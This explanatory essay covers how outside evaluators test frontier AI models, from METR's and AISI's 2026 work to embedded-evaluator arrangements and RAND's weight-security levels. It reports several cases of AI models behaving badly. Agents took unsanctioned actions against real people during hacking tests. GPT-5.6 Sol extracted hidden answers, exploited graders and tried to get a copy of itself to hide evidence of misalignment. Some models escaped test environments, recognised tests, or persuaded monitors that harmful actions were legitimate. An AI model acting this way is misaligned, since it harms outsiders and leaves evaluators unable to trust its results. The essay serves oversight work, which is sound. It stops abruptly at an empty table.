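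The evaluator also has to protect people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access during a hacking evaluation so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs over four days. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents had taken sustained action against real people.

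AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the end of September. An evaluator that skimps on security can therefore lose weeks of testing, as well as endanger outsiders. But tighter security also has a drawback, because an agent without normal internet access may be unable to show everything it could do for an attacker.

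### Drawing out the model's ability and reading the results

Before the test runs begin, the evaluator has to get the model working as well as it can, or the model will look weaker than it is. This work, called elicitation, includes writing good prompts, choosing tools and building the software that lets the model take one step after another. The same model can score very differently with different software, which is why OpenAI's setup guide was useful to METR.

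METR began testing GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR noted that the wording of its prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

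| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An automatic grader that checked only the final answer could have accepted many of the exploits as solutions, which would have made the estimate more than twenty times the standard one. Someone therefore has to examine what the model did in each run, even when a computer can mark the answers. But careful review couldn't make this measurement reliable, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

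METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence for it came from the company being evaluated.

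METR had a similar problem with Claude models that were too capable for its tasks to measure well. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. By June, METR (2026) was running Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR did see weaknesses, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success in open-ended research. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the model's place on the existing trend and a little extra information from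 Anthropic.

METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. An evaluator can hardly do that in the ten days before a release. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An evaluator without unused, difficult tasks may have no useful tests to run when the model arrives.

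### How many runs are enough

Measuring a rare behaviour requires many runs rather than hard tasks. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model sabotages its assigned work, and sees no sabotage in *n* independent runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

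To put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate, the evaluator needs 3,000 runs with no cases. If each run takes two hours and 100 can run in parallel, testing takes 60 hours, plus the time to read transcripts. At 16 hours per run, testing would take 480 hours, or 20 days around the clock, which is longer than METR had with Opus 5.5.

Reading the transcripts takes even more work. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 transcripts would take 750 hours, or ten business days for nine or ten people working full-time. If they read only 300 chosen at random and found no cases of a behaviour that only a person would notice, they could bound its rate at 1 in 100. Another AI model could read everything instead, but if it caught only 80% of cases, the evaluator would need 3,750 clean runs to support the original claim. A single case of sabotage would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would need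 roughly 4,700 runs.

Even 3,000 clean runs might not be very reassuring. If the company's agents carried out a million similar tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. The runs must also resemble the work the model will do after release. If the evaluator used 30 scenarios and repeated each 100 times, it would learn a lot about those scenarios and much less about others. An evaluator short of time will be tempted to repeat scenarios because writing new ones takes longer.

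### From the report to the release decision

METR (2026) based its assessment of Anthropic's September releases mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests, including one of open-ended research and a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It could not have produced scores on 212 benchmarks itself in ten days, but using Anthropic's scores meant depending on the company to report them fully and accurately.

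For Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the later Mythos 5.2, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Developer review can correct errors and protect secrets, but it can also weaken a report unless the evaluator is at least allowed to disclose that something is missing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to share its overall conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion depends on evidence they can't check.

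The developer then has to respond, ideally by fixing problems or explaining why it disagrees. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. This takes time, so if the findings arrive the day before a release, the developer must either postpone the release or go ahead with the problem unsolved. A commitment that includes testing but no time for repairs does not help the developer make that choice well.

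The release decision for Opus 5.5 shows how a developer may use an outside result. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports that the model was far from replacing the company's research staff, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". But METR had written that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Its findings can be consistent with Anthropic's decision without confirming it, and a reader of the system card's summary could easily miss the difference. Both documents appeared on September 22, so the public could not read METR's summary and object before then.

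### Late changes and models that recognise tests

The released model may differ from the one the evaluator tested. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and based them on an early snapshot. It found that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic published this summary in the system card on November 9, almost seven weeks later. By then METR had completed its October study, which used much more internal information, and it directed readers to that study for its broader view.

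More time for testing can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply. OpenAI avoided this with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final version. If the evaluator doesn't get the final version, it could repeat some of its tests just before release, although a small repeat can only detect large changes. In the earlier illustration, 300 new runs without sabotage would rule out only sabotage rates above about 1 in 100.

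Which tests a release needs also depends on what has changed since the last evaluation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the two products are the same model with different safeguards, so one test of the underlying model's abilities covers both. A test of one product's safeguards, however, provides little evidence about the other's. Similarly, a company that replaces a filter after the evaluation needs to retest the safeguards but not the underlying model. Further training could make both tests out of date.

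Even an unchanged model may behave differently in a test, because some models can recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. This is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both evaluation awareness and deception could appear harmless in testing and act differently after release. It argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, to address this.

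Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness by having an investigator examine a model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the findings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

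Suppose that in the sabotage illustration, the model behaved well in 43% of the 3,000 runs only because it had recognised a test. Then only 1,710 runs would count as evidence about ordinary use, and the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570. The problem could be much worse if the model recognised precisely those scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, since the remaining runs would then hardly test for sabotage.

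GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and in incidents that OpenAI reported, it had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but it means that a model's record, whether clean or bad, is not straightforward evidence of safety.

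METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot check whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It has therefore tried assessing whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of this kind "much more promising" for judging misalignment than assessing one model at release. Company-wide assessments also cover models that a company uses internally and may never release.

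### Turning access into evidence

Leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. Access only lets an evaluator look for problems. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company and find nothing wrong, but that would be weak evidence of safety if the evaluator would probably have missed a serious problem.

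In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats evaluations as scientific experiments and recommends asking what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. METR measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed software tasks, and the result changed enormously depending on how METR treated cheating. This supports the claim that the model cheats a lot, but not any precise claim about its capabilities. Someone who knew only that METR had a version without guardrails and could read the raw reasoning would probably trust the measurement more than METR did.

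An evaluation would be better if the evaluator and the developer agreed beforehand which result would count against the developer's claim. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic, and people can disagree about what that word means after seeing the results. If the two sides had chosen a number and a way to measure it, there would have been less room to argue, although they might have chosen badly. They would also need to agree on what the developer does if the result goes against it, which the 2023 White House commitments left open.

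Evaluators should also measure how often their methods miss problems. A developer could secretly train some copies of a model to misbehave in particular ways and mix them with normal copies. If the evaluator found only six of ten planted problems, a clean result for the real model would deserve less confidence. This test could also replace the 80% detection rate assumed in the sample-size illustration with a measured one. But planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so the measured rate could be too high.

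Other researchers also need a way to check the evaluator's work. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He points out that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the tested version available after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the work. Researchers repeating the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would also need METR's decisions about which runs to count as cheating, because those decisions moved the estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270.

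## Who evaluates, and what makes them independent

A company that says outsiders evaluated its model may mean that they tested the model, reviewed the company's own risk analysis, or audited whether the company followed its policy. People often confuse these jobs, and a good result in one is little evidence about the others. For example, a company can fully comply with a weak policy, or reach the right conclusion about a model through poor reasoning.

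### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Testers work on the model itself. They include METR, Apollo Research, two government bodies (AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States), and specialist firms hired by developers, such as Irregular. AISI publishes its own reports, even when they embarrass a developer. On August 4, 2026, it reported the unsanctioned actions in its July hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic released that analysis on October 23 alongside a new AISI report, so readers could compare the developer's explanation with the tester's.

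A reviewer reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports it. METR has done this for the parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, covers chemical and biological weapons. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes SecureBio's pilot review of the February report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe was very small but not negligible for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for novel ones.

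A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion without being convinced by its argument. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. But METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Much of that evidence came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed because it found other evidence more persuasive, including its own tests of the model.

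An auditor compares what the company did with what it promised. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside check of procedure, but embedded evaluators would do much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants them to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess both how a company trains its models and the finished models.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and produce new evidence, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This would make it easier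 to tell when a company is wrong, but only if its claims are precise enough to be proven wrong. Open-ended investigation doesn't require such claims, and it might find dangers the company made no claims about.

### What independence consists of

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic separately lists the freedom to publish. An evaluator could meet the definition of independence and still have good reason to fear the company's reaction to a harsh report.

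In most cases the company chooses the evaluator. Anthropic picked METR and the consulting firm Accenture, and its policy has a separate clause on choosing reviewers for Risk Reports. A company may prefer an evaluator who is competent but gentle, which can affect the results even if everyone is honest. Cotra thinks the best defence is for evaluators to publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can see which are "competent and hard-hitting".

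Payment can have a similar effect. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Neither exists yet. Anthropic is discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits in which the evaluators would use their own funds for part of the work. This would make them less dependent on Anthropic, but they would have to raise the money elsewhere and might be able to afford fewer people.

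Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc points out that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if it fell out with Anthropic.

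Personal ties are harder to avoid. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. People also move from developers to evaluators. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move from Anthropic to METR. Such recruits know where problems are likely to be, but they may end up judging former colleagues' work. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with such ties would probably struggle to find enough experts.

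A company's control over publication can range from a veto over the whole report to a narrow right to remove certain passages. An evaluator may write more cautiously under a veto, even if the company never uses it. The public may also never learn that a company stopped a report, so the publication of some critical reports does not show that no others were suppressed.

Redaction does less harm if the evaluator is allowed to tell readers what difference it made. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four developers, METR could state that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers would have to guess whether the missing passages supported or undermined those conclusions.

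Even an evaluator with a firm right to publish may hold back findings if it expects to lose access afterwards. But a developer needs to be able to end an arrangement if, for instance, the evaluator leaks secrets. A contract could therefore list the permitted grounds for ending access and have someone other than the developer decide whether they apply.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

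On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, an open letter proposed rules for such arrangements. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms, though all signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

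1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourage them to share where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
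3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without a filter, and allow them to publish their findings and evidence. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
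4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after a bad report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments. They should also be able to talk candidly with staff one to one. Exceptions should protect only the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

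These conditions still let the company choose its evaluators, though finding several friendly ones is harder than finding one. The conditions also don't require the company to act on the findings. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six people, who have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The team has an enforceable contract and works separately from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other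 projects.

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers and has so far placed only METR in the highest.

| Tier | Information the evaluator gets | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides is necessary for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator may publish its opinion of them |
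| 3 | Similar to an employee's, including how training proceeds and safeguards work in practice | Similar to tier 2 |

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the categories, such as a word-for-word copy of confidential intellectual property. METR may still tell readers what access and information it actually received. Set against the Forum's conditions, the arrangements do fairly well on access and less well on protection:

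| Forum's condition | What Anthropic has arranged | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR is a nonprofit with social ties to developers. Anthropic pays Accenture, which is also a major customer | METR comes close. Accenture's other business with Anthropic conflicts with the condition |
| Several evaluators | METR, Accenture and SecureBio, with talks under way with Hugging Face and others | Partly met, since only METR has tier 3 access |
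| Openness | METR can publish without approval and describe its access, but Anthropic decides disputes over redactions | Mostly met for publication. The reported terms include neither a time limit on redactions nor a right to address the board |
| Protection from retaliation | METR may use its own money for part of the work | The reported terms include no guarantee of continued access or protection from lawsuits |
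| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Mostly met, but the Forum would allow only the exception for customers and other third parties |

By default, Anthropic doesn't share its models' architecture, or internal design, with evaluators, because they also work with its competitors and could leak it by accident. Anthropic considers this information rarely relevant to risk and will share it, with explicit internal approval, when it is. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, METR would need to know about the architecture to judge whether monitoring still worked, and would have to ask Anthropic for permission to see it.

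Preparing material for an outside evaluator can uncover problems before the evaluator reads any of it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Without the work for METR, the fourth case might have remained unknown for much longer.

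Leaders of other companies also called for embedded evaluators in September. The Forum's letter links to statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. 春夏冬 quotes Altman as promising to do the same as Anthropic. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. By the end of September, OpenAI had published principles for third-party assessments.

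In October, METR reported on a pilot exercise in which it stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models internally and found several new vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). A pilot exercise gives an evaluator much less than the ongoing access that Amodei proposed, because the company can change the monitoring system after the evaluator has finished.

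### METR's October review

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's argument that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the August report and did not have the new embedded team's access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved a method, but did not change any conclusions.

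The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The assessment covered Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff already used heavily.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Several others concern the models' goals. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe under most of the kinds of misbehaviour it considers.

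Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 15, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. This makes their agreement much less reassuring than it sounds, because developers are trying to make models more capable and the conclusion may not hold for the next one. It might last longer if good goals or strong safeguards kept the risk low.

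The reviewers' most general objection was that Anthropic's methods might not have detected a high risk if there had been one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before reading the report, someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. A good method reports a low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and misses a high risk 5 percent of the time. If it reports a low risk, the chance that the risk is high falls to about 0.6 percent. If the method instead misses a high risk 60 percent of the time, but is otherwise the same, the chance falls only to about 6.6 percent. A reviewer should therefore consider how often a method fails, as well as its result.

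The reviewers also objected to the benchmark for covert capabilities, which Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The benchmark doesn't cover some ways of doing this, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models later used such tactics in real incidents. Anthropic had also argued that hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations was unlikely to cause serious harm. Some incidents fitted this category, and the reviewers thought this cast doubt on the argument for the whole category.

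Readers of the public report alone could not have reached all of these conclusions. The internal version included past examples of worrying behaviour and showed how the monitoring system had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that there was more risk of models sabotaging safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Readers can learn from the review that the hidden evidence suggests greater risk, but they still can't judge how strong that evidence is.

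Jurkovic and colleagues also recommended that Anthropic have people attack the whole monitoring system to find ways around it. They noted that the report omitted the risk that AI could undermine the company's own decisions about safety, and recommended adding it. For example, a misaligned model could persuade managers to weaken the monitoring instead of having to evade it.

Redactions also affected the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading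 indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate but concealed how close the company might be to a threshold that can make outside review compulsory.

METR's two documents of November 5 also show that an evaluator can have deep access without the tier 3 right to publish. METR had extensive private data for both, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information rather than only information in set categories. In its assessment of research speed, METR found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

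### Standards and assurance levels

There is still no agreed standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the Accenture partnership. The Forum's letter offers its AEF-1 standard as an example of terms companies and evaluators could adopt, and cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the early uses. Standard terms would help a small evaluator negotiate, because it could point to other companies that had already accepted them.

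Miles Brundage, who signed the Forum's letter, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. The lowest level is close to current practice, in which outsiders examine a system for a limited time and with limited access. At the highest level, auditors would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that work even if the company tries to deceive them. The results could then be reliable enough for international treaties.

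The October review would probably rank low on such a scale. The reviewers could find weak reasoning in Anthropic's document, but they couldn't independently check whether the document described the monitoring system accurately. METR's embedded team should be able to examine the system itself, but it still wouldn't reach the highest level if it had to trust Anthropic to show it every relevant log.

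A promise of "independent review" can mean anything from reading a document to spending months inside the company. Promising an audit at a particular level before release would tell outsiders what to expect. But a level based mainly on access could give too much credit to a poor evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

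### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

SE Gyges does not think METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He objects to METR's social ties and argues that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges responds that METR cannot check Anthropic the way a government regulator can check a bank.

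The 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged illustrate the objection about staffing. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading them all would take 2.3 million hours, or about 190 years for METR's six people working 2,000 hours a year each. They will have to rely on samples and on AI to do most of the reading. If they use Claude, one of Anthropic's models will be helping to check the others, so they would also need to test how well it finds problems.

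Pooled or government funding could pay for more staff and make evaluators less afraid of losing money after a bad report, but it would do little to secure their access. AISI is part of the British government and doesn't need Anthropic's money, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI to test. METR may soon pay for some of its own work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. A common fund would also need rules for choosing evaluators, because otherwise a company could pick the most lenient one and have the fund pay for it.

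AI evaluators are in a much weaker position than car crash testers. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, as an example of how voluntary testing can work. Manufacturers take part because good safety ratings are valuable to them, and if one refuses, the tester can buy its car from a dealer. An AI evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model or the company's records of what the model did during training.

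A legal right of access would address this weakness more directly than new funding. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, in effect accepting that voluntary arrangements aren't enough. If such a law also let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators and settle disputes over redactions, METR's position would be closer to that of a bank supervisor. For now, METR's main protection is the right to tell the public what access it has. Anthropic could still cut that access after a harsh report, but it would probably have to explain why.

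## Security standards a developer could be held to

A developer that promises to secure a model has to specify what it will protect and which attackers it expects to stop, so that an auditor has something to measure. A common starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. It describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by the attackers each should withstand. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier developers. Google DeepMind has recommended levels from this scale in its framework, as ailabwatch notes.

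### What needs protecting, and from whom

RAND concentrated on model weights because they combine everything a developer has invested in a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief could use a stolen model without paying for its training, and RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also relatively easy to guard, because they take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice than copying a document, and few people need to read the files directly.

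The techniques behind a model are harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these techniques. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a year's worth of them could get the same result with about a third of the computing power. Researchers keep this knowledge in code, messages and documents as well as in their heads, and can give some of it away in a short conversation. Limiting how much data can leave a building helps protect terabytes of weights, but it doesn't stop someone who remembers a few lines of code.

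An attacker may also want to tamper with a model rather than copy it, for instance by adding a backdoor or corrupting the training data. RAND left tampering out of its 2024 analysis, so a company could reach one of the levels and still be vulnerable to it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover tampering in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote this draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that involves security specialists from developers, government and data centres. They also point out that a misaligned model might act as a kind of insider, sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. Many of the same defences would help, but the first draft, from March 2026, contains none designed specifically for that threat.

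### RAND's five levels

RAND ranks attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. The last column of this table is a rough judgment based on two outside estimates.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical defences | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, limited access rights, regular software updates, basic staff training | Very probably there |
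| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews | There or nearly there |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Estimates differ |
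| SL4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of the weights even while the model runs | Probably not there |
| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, a few extremely reliable suppliers | Not there |

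For a commitment made today, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. RAND did not count insiders among the attackers at SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, a company has to assume that an attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a staff account or knowledge of an unpublished software flaw. RAND put insiders and criminal groups at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment. The defences only partly overlap, however, so an auditor has to check both.

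SL3 also calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two would be 1 in 100, and through four, 1 in 10,000. These odds hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's account can switch off all four, an attacker needs only to take over that account.

RAND defines SL4 as a level that can likely stop most standard operations by leading states, so some attacks may still succeed. If a system stopped 95 percent of them, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year, although they have many other targets.

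Outsiders have trouble telling which level a company has reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai, 2026) put frontier developers broadly at SL3, without adequate protection against stronger attackers. The leader of the SL5 Task Force gave a lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, saying that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. The talk also mentions that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a company where this still happens hasn't fully reached SL2.

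### What general certificates show

Companies often use a general certificate or audit report to show customers that they take security seriously, but the best-known ones were not designed with model weights in mind.

| Standard | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
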